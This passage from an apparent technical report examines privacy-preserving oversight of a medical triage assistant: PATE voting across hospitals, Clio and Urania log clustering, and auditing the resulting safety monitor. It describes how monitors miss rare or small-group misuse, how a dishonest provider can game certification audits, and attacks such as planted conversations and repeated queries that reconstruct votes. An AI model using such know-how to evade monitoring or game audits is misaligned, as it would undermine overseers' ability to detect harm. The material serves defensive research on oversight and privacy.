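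The reason is similar to the one for the limit on detection. If a subgroup has only a few records, changing all of them can't change the output much, so the output can't depend much on them. When two labels are equally likely, any private method gets a subgroup wrong more than one time in six if the subgroup appears fewer than about ln 2/ε times. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the cutoff is six records. At ε = 1 it is below one, so this bound no longer applies. The same argument should hold for hospitals in place of records, so at a total ε of 0.1 the cutoff would be six hospitals, however many cases each had.

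Sanyal and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple private method. It flips each record's label with probability 47.5%, which gives ε = 0.1, and then takes the majority label within each subgroup. The result is wrong about 45% of the time for a subgroup with five records, but almost never for one with 6,000.

The theorem assumes that the right label for one subgroup gives no information about the right label for another, which is too pessimistic for much of medicine. A teacher that learns from older men that chest pain is dangerous also learns something useful about younger women. The assumption is more realistic for a new drug whose side effects resemble nothing in the other records. Public knowledge also weakens the bound, because a monitor can learn from a textbook without using any of the hospitals' privacy budget.

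Sanyal and colleagues found the predicted pattern in image data and law-school records. With very strict privacy, the models were fair only because they were inaccurate for everyone. Once they were accurate overall, stricter privacy widened the accuracy gap between groups. Subgroup size didn't fully explain the gap, though. When the researchers divided celebrity photographs by one set of 11 attributes, private training made the models much less accurate on small subgroups, but it had little effect on subgroups of similar sizes defined by another set.

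### Comparisons with DP-SGD, and evidence from hospitals

PATE seems to handle rare classes better than DP-SGD, which adds noise during training. Uniyal and colleagues compared the two on MNIST at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15, using 50 teachers. PATE's accuracy on the rare eights was at least about twice DP-SGD's, and it varied less between runs. They suggest that DP-SGD's noise obscures what the few eights contribute to each training step, whereas PATE's teachers train without noise.

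On SVHN, both methods classified fewer than 5% of eights correctly, although there were half as many eights as other digits and ε was 5 or 8. PATE's advantage on MNIST may therefore not carry over to harder data.

Another paper with the same main title, *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021), compares the two methods for generating artificial images of digits. PATE again had much smaller effects on the minority classes than DP-SGD. But stricter privacy made PATE generate even fewer examples of those classes, whereas it made DP-SGD generate classes that were more equal in size. If an overseer used a PATE generator to write conversations for the public pool, rare failures might become even rarer.

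Most of the evidence from hospitals concerns DP-SGD. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) tested it on 21,877 intensive-care stays and 112,120 chest X-rays. They decided against PATE because they thought it unrealistic to expect public data in health care. The table shows AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. The first three rows are for logistic regression.

| Task | Without privacy | With privacy | ε |
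|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Stay of more than three days | 0.69 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Need for drugs to raise blood pressure | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 14 diseases on chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

Deaths were much rarer than long stays, and predictions of death lost more than twice as much performance at the same ε. That fits the concern about rare harms. The X-ray result is less convincing. The AUROC had already fallen to 0.51 at an ε of about 174,000, where the privacy noise is very small, so something else in the training must have contributed to the drop.

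Suriyakumar and colleagues found that privacy did not significantly widen the gaps between ethnic groups by the usual measures, probably because it had made the models perform poorly for everyone. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training record affects a given prediction. With privacy, the records of Black patients lost much of their helpful influence on predictions for other Black patients, a change that an auditor who checked only for equal accuracy would have missed.

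Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from their review that the effect on subgroups varies with the type of data and the task. Most of the studies they reviewed didn't report fairness. Fairness is also harder to measure privately for small groups. In the method from *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026), one record can change the estimated difference between two groups by up to 2 divided by the size of the smaller group, so smaller groups need more noise.

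### Would more teachers help?

More teachers would help groups whose cases the hospitals disagree on, because noise is less likely to change the result when the ensemble is larger. They wouldn't help with the racing-heart failure. If 4% of teachers recognise it, an ensemble of 5,000 votes 4,800 to 200 for "safe", so "safe" wins even more reliably. Splitting each hospital's records among several teachers could make the problem worse, because each teacher would have fewer cases to learn from.

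### Asking the right hospitals

Adding more examples of a rare failure to the public pool helps a student that has seen too few of them, unless the teachers label them all "safe". In that case, the overseer needs to change who votes.

In the earlier example, only 50 hospitals with heart units can recognise some bad advice about chest pain. When all 250 hospitals vote, the label is "safe" 99.6% of the time. If the overseer asks only the 50 specialists and they agree, the label is "unsafe" 81% of the time with the same noise. The other 200 hospitals lose no privacy, but the specialists incur the full worst-case privacy loss for each label, because a lead of 50 votes is too small to reduce it.

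The overseer must choose the specialists by a public fact, such as having a heart unit. Choosing hospitals because they have seen the failure would reveal what is in their records. It also wouldn't work for the racing-heart failure, since noise would reverse even a unanimous vote of ten hospitals 43% of the time.

Another option is to give rare cases more votes through upsampling, which Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal list among the variants of PATE with individual privacy budgets. If the hospitals could share records, harmed patients could agree to have theirs copied to several teachers. But to turn ten votes into a majority, each record would have to reach about 13 teachers. After 100 labels with σ = 40, the worst-case ε for those patients would be about 33, compared with 1.8 for everyone else. They would in effect give up their privacy protection, and the consent form should make that clear.

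### A separate channel for single incidents

To learn of one death, or a failure known to ten hospitals, the overseer needs a way to receive reports that doesn't depend on differential privacy. Clinicians at each hospital can already read its records. A law or contract could authorise them to send the overseer a report when they confirm that the assistant's advice contributed to serious harm. The report should contain no more about the patient than the investigation requires, and the hospitals should tell patients that the published ε doesn't cover these reports.

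PATE could help the clinicians decide where to look. Once the overseer has the labels, each hospital can compare them with its own teacher's votes without further privacy loss, as long as the results stay inside the hospital. When its teacher votes "unsafe" and the released label is "safe", the hospital may have seen something that most others haven't, so its clinicians can check the records behind that vote. In the racing-heart example, ten hospitals would each find the disagreement, and the overseer would receive ten reports about the same drug.

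Most disagreements would be the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher wrongly disagreed with 10% of 1,000 labels, its hospital would have 100 conversations to review, which is a lot of work but possible. The hospital could start with those that resemble a recorded injury or death. This process also depends on someone putting a conversation about the new drug into the public pool. Ordinary incident reports don't depend on that, so the hospitals should accept them from staff and patients whether or not any model has flagged a problem.

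## Learning from user logs without reading them

The hospitals' records show what happened to patients after the assistant advised them, while the company that runs the assistant has the conversations themselves. It usually keeps them all in one place and can run a classifier on every conversation without anyone reading it. The privacy question is what the company's own employees, an outside overseer or the public get to see.

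Unlike hospital records, user logs don't show what happened to a patient afterward unless the patient comes back and mentions it. If the assistant tells a patient to wait and the patient collapses that night, the logged conversation looks like any other.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to learn how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Clio*.

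1. A small language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Another model converts each summary into 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings are close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups them into clusters.
3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
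4. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from each remaining cluster and 50 from just outside it. It writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one. It assigned 84% correctly on a similar set about harmful topics. The researchers attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which may also have made the test conversations worse.

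Tamkin and colleagues also used a model to look for private information at each stage of a run on 5,000 real conversations. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. These results are good, but the method offers no guarantee like differential privacy's ε. Its protection depends on several models following their instructions. The researchers chose it because they thought differential privacy would be hard to apply to detailed text.

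### Clio as a safety tool

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations. This claim describes Clio's use for research. In safety runs, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

These runs have found abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio to look for problems it hadn't predicted, both after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections.

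Clio can also show where other monitors fail. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the ratings cluster by cluster with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The triage company could use the same method to find topics on which its monitor and a second model disagree.

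Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model told to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, so the clusters will overstate harm. An overseer needs to allow "nothing" as an answer when asking what was unsafe about the advice.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a harm is absent. They also consider it unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

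### What a minimum cluster size hides

Suppose some people use the triage assistant to learn which symptoms to fake in order to get opioids. The company has 10 million conversations from one month, analyses a random million of them, and drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Even if the clustering perfectly separates this group's conversations from the rest, the group has to be fairly large to appear.

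| Group's conversations in the full logs | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the cluster survives |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | practically zero |
| 400 | 40 | 6% |
| 500 | 50 | 52% |
| 700 | 70 | over 99% |

Forty people with five conversations each would go unnoticed, while 100 such people would have about an even chance of being noticed. If the company analysed all 10 million conversations, 50 people from the group would be enough. But requiring a minimum number of accounts would still hide one person with 10,000 harmful conversations.

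Real clustering is less helpful to the overseer, because it may put a small group of conversations inside a larger cluster. If 50 of the group's conversations end up in a cluster of 2,500 about ordinary pain relief, they make up 2% of it. The 50 summaries that Clio's model reads would include one from the group on average, and none 36% of the time. The model is told to write a title that reflects most of the summaries, so one strange summary probably wouldn't change the title.

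Turning off the minimum size doesn't solve this, because the result also depends on how finely the system divides the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues keep their number of clusters secret because it could indicate how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

### Why a minimum size doesn't guarantee privacy

A minimum size can also fail to protect the people it is meant for. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. The system suppresses the high-frustration category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that the remaining user belongs there. Adding noise to the counts would prevent this.

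Planted conversations are a more serious threat. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, added conversations designed to expose the patient's illness, and read the resulting cluster descriptions. With Claude models and 1,000 conversations, the attacker named the right illness for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for a model guessing without Clio's output.

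The attack was much weaker on larger datasets. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, a version that guessed only when confident extracted the illness of 2% of patients, but its guesses were always right. Differential privacy is meant to protect those few patients as well as the average one.

Anthropic told the researchers that it recognised the risk and was working on better filtering and tighter access. In its appendix, Anthropic calls planting conversations extremely difficult in practice, because an attacker wouldn't know a study's question or dates in advance and random sampling would have to select the planted conversations. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters it was about to publish, and the team identified none. That audit tested what people could learn from published results, so it doesn't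 settle whether planting would work.

The team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. Larger minimums protect users better, but they hide larger groups of misusers from anyone who works only with the published clusters.

### Urania's formal guarantee

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system by Google researchers that keeps most of Clio's steps but adds differential privacy. The system divides the privacy budget among the steps that use the conversations.

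1. A language model summarises each conversation, and another model converts the summary into numbers, as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres, at a cost of ε_c. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never releases the assignments.
3. It adds noise to the size of each cluster, at a cost of ε_size, and skips clusters that seem too small.
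4. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, at a cost of ε_hist, and keeps the most common keywords.
5. A model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step receives no conversations, so this step is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. The privacy guarantee also doesn't depend on any model following instructions. If the first model copied a patient's name into a summary, the name could slightly influence the clustering, but it couldn't appear in a description unless it was on the keyword list or the last model generated it by chance.

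The total privacy loss is ε_c + ε_hist + ε_size, plus the loss from building the keyword list if that also uses private conversations. Liu and colleagues set ε_size to 1 and used an additional ε of 1 to build the list. They ran Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and compared its results with those from a simplified version of Clio that they built.

| ε_c | ε_hist | Total ε | Share of the simplified Clio's topics found | Private summary preferred by a language model |
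|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Without noise, Urania found 91% of the topics, so most of the loss comes from the noise added for privacy. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. Even a total ε of 5 is a weak guarantee, since an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms could still detect that a conversation was in the data up to 99.4% of the time.

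The last column is probably weak evidence about usefulness for oversight, despite its surprisingly good results. When the judge scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Some private summaries were also wrong in ways an overseer would notice. Urania put a conversation about whether the assistant spoke Russian under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because the keyword list had no suitable word. Liu and colleagues think people might judge the loss of detail more harshly than the model did.

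The membership test is also weak evidence. The researchers ran each system 200 times on 100 artificial conversations, and in half of the runs one of the conversations was a sensitive one about health. They then tried to tell from the summaries whether it had been included. The test's AUROC was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the simplified Clio, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of each figure is about 0.04, so the difference could easily be chance. Urania also ran at ε = 21, where the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing, so its low score may only mean the attack was poor.

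### A minimum size set by the noise

Differential privacy imposes its own minimum group size. When Urania builds its keyword list from private conversations, it keeps a word only if the word's noisy count passes a threshold, set high enough that a word from a single conversation almost never makes the list. By Liu and colleagues' formula, with five keywords per conversation and δ = 10⁻⁶, a word must appear in about 66 conversations to have an even chance of making the list at ε = 1, and in about 540 at ε = 0.1. A new drug's name would probably be missing from the list until it came up that often, however dangerous the advice about it was.

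Later systems work better with small privacy budgets. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) drops the clustering step. A language model suggests topics from a noisy list of common keywords, assigns each conversation to one of them, and repeats the process within each topic. The paper compares Calliope with Urania at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10, giving Urania twice the stated budget. A model judge matched conversations to Calliope's topic descriptions much more reliably than to Urania's, and Urania's results deteriorated quickly at small ε.

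At very small ε, however, no keywords may pass the threshold, and the model suggests topics from its general knowledge instead. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a graceful failure, since the topics can still make sense. But it could mislead an overseer, because a sensible list of triage topics might contain nothing learned from the logs.

*SHIP* (2026), another recent system, includes a test that would help here. The test breaks a report into single statements and measures how many of them the data support and how many true statements the report leaves out.

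### Google's study of image requests

In November 2026, Google published *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), which applied Urania to a sample of 2.1 million real Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people had created or edited images. The researchers sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters in five categories and dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. A model also answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to change the lighting, and they saw only the totals.

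They report ε ≤ 0.04 for all the statistics together, far below the values in the original tests. Random sampling can account for part of the difference, because most conversations never enter the analysis. If each one enters with probability p and the analysis itself has a guarantee of ε, the overall guarantee is

ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)).

For example, sampling one in 100 conversations would lower the overall ε of an analysis from 1.6 to about 0.04. That guarantee covers a single conversation, so the ε for a person with 50 conversations could be up to 2.

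Nobody on the team looked at an image or an individual prompt, which limits what the study could find. Tucker-Ray and colleagues give the example of someone who uploads a picture of a dog and one of a world leader, with the request "make this look like this". A reader can't tell the purpose from the text alone, and a harmful edit with an equally vague request would be just as hard to detect. The researchers also couldn't check the model's labels by hand, see what images Gemini returned, or link conversations from the same user.

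The study's method was also poorly suited to discovering new trends in one category, social and viral images, because the researchers kept only clusters that matched trends they already knew from the press, social media and blog posts. An overseer looking for unknown misuse would need to start with the clusters that match no known trend.

### How long logs last, and who can open them

None of these systems can find a pattern in conversations that the company has deleted. In the earlier example, a group needed about 500 conversations in the full logs to have an even chance of appearing. A group that produces 100 a month would reach that number in five months if the company kept the logs, but if the company deletes everything after 30 days, the logs hold only about 100 of the group's conversations at any time.

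Retention periods vary widely, even within one company. Anthropic's 30-day rule for business customers of two of its models was controversial. Plushcap (2025), summarizing an Anthropic blog post from August 2025, reports that Anthropic would keep consumers' data for five years if they allowed it to train models on their conversations. Anthropic would also use the data to improve classifiers that detect harmful use. Users could change their choice at any time.

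People can read some of these conversations. Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews that its Trust and Safety team may review any conversation with Claude that is flagged for breaking the usage policy. Tamkin and colleagues say that a few designated staff do this review in a secure environment.

Anthropic left business customers out of the published research, both the 2024 study and *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, a pilot in which three outside teams each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio. Anthropic's safety runs cover some traffic from businesses that build products on Claude, but not customers with zero-retention agreements. A triage assistant built on Claude would probably fall into one of these groups.

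Logs that a company keeps can also end up in court. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a US magistrate judge in the case ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended for new conversations in September 2025. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search them itself and hand over only the relevant ones. A district judge upheld the November order in January 2026. Removing identifying details protects users less than any of the systems described here, because the publishers' lawyers and experts can still read what users wrote.

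### Comparison with teacher voting

Log analysis and teacher voting are good at different jobs.

| Method | Finding unknown patterns | Producing a reusable monitor | Acting on one dangerous conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, for research | Yes, above the minimum size | No | No |
| Clio, for safety | Yes, including some smaller groups | No, but it can reveal a monitor's mistakes | Only if the conversation is in a suspicious cluster |
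| Urania | Only common patterns | No | No |
| Teacher voting (PATE) | No | Yes | Not from the private records, but the monitor can flag new conversations |

Teachers label only what the overseer submits, so they can vote on a failure only if someone has already thought of it. Clio and Urania instead start from what people discussed, but they produce descriptions and totals, so the company still has to build a way to judge new conversations.

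The company can build that monitor for its own use without PATE. It can train an ordinary classifier on its logs, run it on every conversation and let authorised staff open the ones it flags. PATE becomes useful if the company wants to give the monitor to an outside overseer, because a monitor trained directly on the logs might reveal what users wrote.

A large company could then get a much stronger guarantee than the hospitals can. If it divided its users among 5,000 teachers, with all of a user's conversations going to the same teacher, and set σ = 500, the worst-case ε for 1,000 labels would be 0.43. Noise would reverse a 3,000-to-2,000 vote 8% of the time. This ε covers everything a user has written, whereas Urania's covers one conversation. Under Urania, a user with ten conversations could have an ε of up to 50 at the strictest setting in the table. The company would still need to know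 which advice in its logs was unsafe, and the outcomes needed to determine this are mostly in the hospitals' records.

The methods could also work together. The hospitals can't vote on the bad advice about a racing heart until someone adds a conversation about it to the public pool. If enough patients ask about the new drug that causes the symptom, Clio or Urania could show that the topic exists, even though nothing in the logs marks the advice as wrong. Clinicians could then act out a few such conversations, and the hospitals whose teachers disagreed with the released label could check their own records. Nobody appears to have tried this. The logs and the hospital records would have separate privacy budgets, but the two would add up for a patient who appears in both.

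## Auditing an overseer whose records and votes are hidden

Before anyone relies on the overseer's monitor, an auditor should check both that it catches unsafe advice and that training it revealed no more about the hospitals' records than the published ε allows. Either can be true while the other is false. *SnapAudit* describes a common coding mistake in which a programmer passes the variance of the noise to a function that takes the standard deviation. With σ = 40, the aggregator would then add noise with a standard deviation of 1,600. The labels would be more private than promised, but even a unanimous vote of 250 hospitals would produce the wrong label 46% of the time.

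### Mistakes that an auditor can't trace

The auditor can freely test the released monitor on public conversations, but explaining a mistake is harder. Suppose the monitor approves advice to ignore a racing heart, and the auditor finds that a similar conversation in the public pool is labeled "safe". Noise may have reversed a correct vote, most hospitals may never have seen such a case, or many of them may have trained their teachers badly. The overseer would need to respond differently to each cause, but the auditor can't tell from the label which one it was.

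The auditor could query the aggregator for the label again. If the hospitals had voted 150 to 100 for "unsafe" and noise reversed the result, a majority of nine new answers would be "unsafe" 98% of the time. Nine extra labels would barely raise the worst-case ε after the first 1,000, but checking 100 doubtful labels this way would raise it from 6.0 to 8.6.

A single faulty teacher is much harder to find. Suppose St Mary's accidentally swapped the two labels when it trained its teacher. The noise hides the effect of any single vote, so the released labels wouldn't reveal the fault. St Mary's would notice when it compared its teacher's votes with the labels, since nearly all of them would differ. An outside auditor can't make that comparison, and a hospital that votes dishonestly won't report itself. Wang points out in a 2024 thesis that PATE and its many variants assume honest participants.

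A patient harmed by the assistant's advice may want to contest the monitor's verdict that the advice was safe. The overseer can show the patient which labelled conversations in the pool most resemble theirs, but not the records behind those labels. The patient's own record is more useful, and the patient can consent to a clinician reviewing it. The review may show that the monitor was wrong about this conversation, but it won't explain why the hospitals' votes produced a monitor that makes this mistake.

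### The price of a private failure rate

Public test conversations may not contain the failures that matter most, so the auditor will also want a test on real cases. Each hospital could set aside records that its teacher never learned from, have its clinicians judge from the outcomes which advice was unsafe, and run the monitor on those conversations. The hospital would report only how many unsafe conversations the monitor missed. The aggregator would sum the hospitals' counts, add noise to the total and give the result to the auditor.

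Suppose the hospitals supply 40 cases each, or 10,000 in all, and the monitor misses unsafe advice in 0.1% of them, for an expected 10 failures. Even without noise, the number of failures would vary between samples of that size, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3.2. To protect one case, the count needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 1.4 at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1. The two errors are independent, so their variances add.

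The table also covers a small group of patients, such as those who speak little English, who account for 500 of the cases.

| Test cases | Expected failures | Sampling error | Total error, ε = 1 | Total error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, with a failure rate of 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| 500 from the small group, at the same rate | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 14.2 |
| 500 from the small group, at ten times the rate | 5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 14.3 |

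At ε = 1, the privacy noise adds little to the uncertainty about the overall rate. At ε = 0.1, the noise is larger than the number of misses the auditor wants to count. If 100 of the 10,000 conversations contain unsafe advice, 10 misses mean a sensitivity of 90%, but with an error of 14 the auditor couldn't distinguish that from 76% or from a perfect score. The test would still expose a monitor that never flagged anything, because it would miss all 100.

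Problems in the small group are harder to detect. If the monitor fails its members ten times as often as everyone else, the auditor should expect 5 failures instead of 0.5. At ε = 1, that difference is nearly three times the error the auditor would expect if the rates were equal. At ε = 0.1, it is about a third of the error. The auditor would need about 5,000 cases from the group at ε = 0.1 to see the problem as clearly as with 500 cases at ε = 1.

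Noise stops being the main source of error once the number of cases exceeds 2/(pε²), where p is the failure rate. For a rate of 0.1%, that is 2,000 cases at ε = 1 and 200,000 at ε = 0.1. Breaking the total down by age band adds no privacy loss, because each case falls into only one band. Three separate breakdowns of the same cases, by age, sex and language, triple the loss. This amount of noise protects one case at a time, but protecting everything a hospital contributed would require 40 times as much, or a standard deviation of 57 at ε = 1.

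### Keeping the test sealed

An overseer whose model is hidden can cheat in an audit if it knows the test data in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied audits that use cryptography to certify a hidden model. They played a dishonest provider that knows the test data beforehand and invents training data to suit it. A model honestly trained on the invented data had over 99% accuracy in the audit but less than 30% on new examples from the same source. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not reveal the cheating. Six of the nine published certification schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

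In the triage example, the overseer chooses the public pool but not its labels, which probably makes such an attack harder. A dishonest overseer could still train the monitor on extra examples that resemble the test. Luck and colleagues conclude that the test data must be independent of both the model and its training data. The hospitals could arrange this as follows.

1. The overseer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the finished monitor. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it fixes the monitor's weights without revealing them, and the overseer can't later swap in different ones.
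2. Each hospital then draws its test cases from recent records.
3. The hospitals run the committed monitor on those cases, and the aggregator releases the noisy number of misses.
4. Anyone who later uses the monitor checks it against the commitment.

The test cases never leave the hospitals, so the overseer learns about them only from the noisy total. The noise also makes it harder to tailor the next monitor to the same test. But repeated audits of the same cases use up more of those patients' privacy budget. Using fresh cases for each audit avoids both the tailoring and the extra use of the budget. The auditor also has to trust the hospitals' judgment of which advice was unsafe, because nobody outside can check it against the records.

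### Reading the votes through the noise

An attacker who repeats a query can estimate the vote counts with far fewer answers than it takes to guess one hospital's vote. With two labels, suppose the aggregator answers the same query many times and a share s of the answers is "safe". The gap between the vote counts is then approximately

√2 · σ · Φ⁻¹(s),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the normal probability function used earlier. If 81% of answers are "safe" and σ = 40, the gap is about 50, so the hospitals voted 150 to 100. After 100 answers, the typical error in each count is about four votes. After 1,000, it is 1.3 votes.

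Wang and colleagues built an attack that also works with more than two labels.

1. The attacker submits the same query repeatedly and records how often each label comes back.
2. A program searches for vote counts that would produce those frequencies, given the known amount of noise.
3. Only the differences between counts affect the answers, so the program shifts all the counts equally until they add up to the number of teachers.

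Researchers tested the attack on votes that 250 teachers had cast on 15 images from each of two digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN. The attacker had to stay within the usual privacy budgets, with ε of 1.97 on MNIST and 4.96 on SVHN. On average, the attack put about 28 of the 250 votes under the wrong label on MNIST (an error of 0.11) and about 12 on SVHN (0.05). With 10,000 queries per image, the error was often as low as 0.03. Attacks with a lower privacy loss were, if anything, slightly more accurate, so a tighter budget may not prevent them.

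More noise can make the attack easier. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a vote was 250 to 0 or 230 to 20. With σ = 40, both votes will usually produce 1,000 identical answers. With σ = 100, the minority label should come back about 39 times in the first case and 69 in the second, so the attacker can tell them apart, even though the worst-case ε for those 1,000 answers falls from 6.0 to 2.2. This effect is limited because very large noise makes every answer nearly random. In Wang's thesis, the attack's error on one image was highest with almost no noise, fell as the noise increased, and was rising again by σ = 400.

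The attack doesn't break the formal guarantee, which limits what the answers reveal about the teachers' training records. Changing one hospital's records moves one vote, and after 1,000 answers the attacker's estimate is still too rough to reveal that change reliably. The total number of votes for each label describes all the hospitals together, and the guarantee was not designed to hide it.

The person described in the query may be at greater risk. The 250 teachers in Wang and colleagues' census experiment agreed less about people with doctorates, even though the researchers had removed the columns on education. The attack guessed "doctorate" whenever fewer than 75% of teachers agreed, and 75% of those guesses were right when half the people tested had doctorates. At the dataset's actual rate of about 1%, only about 3% of those guesses would be right, so the attack is a weak way to identify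 an individual. It could still support discrimination against a group, and the researchers expect attacks to improve with more teachers or with several examples from the same group.

In the triage example, a divided vote might be a sign that a patient has an unusual condition or belongs to a group that few hospitals treat. This matters only if the overseer submits real patients' conversations, since conversations that clinicians acted out don't describe real patients.

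Storing each answer and returning it whenever the same query comes back only stops exact repeats, so an attacker can get round it by changing a word. The aggregator can't recognise even exact repeats if it never sees the query, as in the encrypted CaPC protocol. Wang suggests grouping similar queries and limiting the number from each group. Attackers might then write queries that look different but produce the same votes, and nobody has tested either the limit or this way around it. The hospitals can prevent repeats more easily than an open service, because they can require the overseer to submit the whole pool of queries at once and remove near-duplicates before any teacher votes. Storing answers would also stop the auditor from repeating a query to trace a wrong label, so the auditor would need a separate allowance for that.

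### Testing the privacy claim

The easiest privacy test uses no records. The auditor feeds the aggregator made-up votes, such as 150 to 100, a million times and counts how often the minority label wins. With σ = 40, that label should win 18.8% of the time. If a programmer had set σ to 38, the figure would be 17.6%, and a million trials would easily reveal the difference. The test wouldn't show whether two hospitals' teachers learned from the same patient, or how much a real record can affect a teacher's vote.

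To measure that, auditors usually plant a record. They run the system many times, with and without the record, and try to tell from the output whether it was there. Differential privacy limits how well they can do, so their success gives a lower bound on ε. For example, if they detect the planted record 60% of the time and raise false alarms 30% of the time, ε must be at least ln(60/30), or 0.69, assuming δ is negligible and there are enough trials to ignore chance.

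*Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) contains the first audits of this kind for PATE, CaPC and PromptPATE. The audits used 200 or 250 teachers and three attackers. The first attacker adds an ordinary record and repeats one query, while the second does the same with a deliberately mislabelled record. The third also plants a harmful record but can use only ordinary queries, like those an overseer would submit to train a student.

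Each label reveals so little that the auditors needed about 100 million trials per query. They couldn't train 250 teachers that many times, so for PATE and CaPC they trained a smaller number, estimated how often each label would get a vote, and simulated the rest. Their results for those two methods depend on how realistic the simulation is.

Repeated queries leaked far more than ordinary ones. With ordinary queries, PATE leaked almost nothing, CaPC leaked more, and PromptPATE leaked the most. Chadha and colleagues attribute this order to how easily one record can change a teacher's vote. PATE assigns records to teachers at random, so an attacker can't predict which teacher will learn from the planted record or what else that teacher will see. In CaPC, each party's data are fixed, and in PromptPATE, each teacher has only one example.

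The 250 hospitals have fixed data, as in CaPC, so the very low figure for PATE may not apply to them. The researchers warn that ordinary queries may appear safe only because their own attacks were weak. They tried to design records that would change a teacher's vote on many queries, but for PATE these worked no better than simple mislabelled records.

The researchers also calculated the leakage exactly for particular pairs of votes and found that it was lower than the data-dependent bound PATE normally uses. The hospitals might therefore be able to release more labels for the same privacy budget ε. But to guarantee this in advance, someone would have to find the worst case over all possible pairs of votes, and the researchers found no practical way to do that.

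Newer audits focus on teachers that are prompted language models. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) planted a distinctive string of characters in one teacher's examples, then asked the model to give a particular answer if it had seen the string. With noisy voting, the leakage they measured rose with the claimed ε. Their attacker saw the noisy vote counts as well as the winning label, which is more information than the overseer would receive.

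*SnapAudit* reduces the computation an audit needs by separating the model's answers from the noise. It runs the language model 10,000 times with and without the planted example, saves the votes, and then adds simulated noise 400,000 times. Using only the winning labels, it measured an ε of at least 0.94 where the claimed value was 1, and at least 15.1 where it was 16. Many systems set the noise with an older formula that adds too little when ε is large. When the researchers used this formula, the measured ε was 17.3 where the claimed value was 16. They also tested the effect of confusing variance with standard deviation in a system with σ = 0.85. There the mistake reduces the noise instead of increasing it, and the audit measured an ε of 9.6 where the claimed value was 8.

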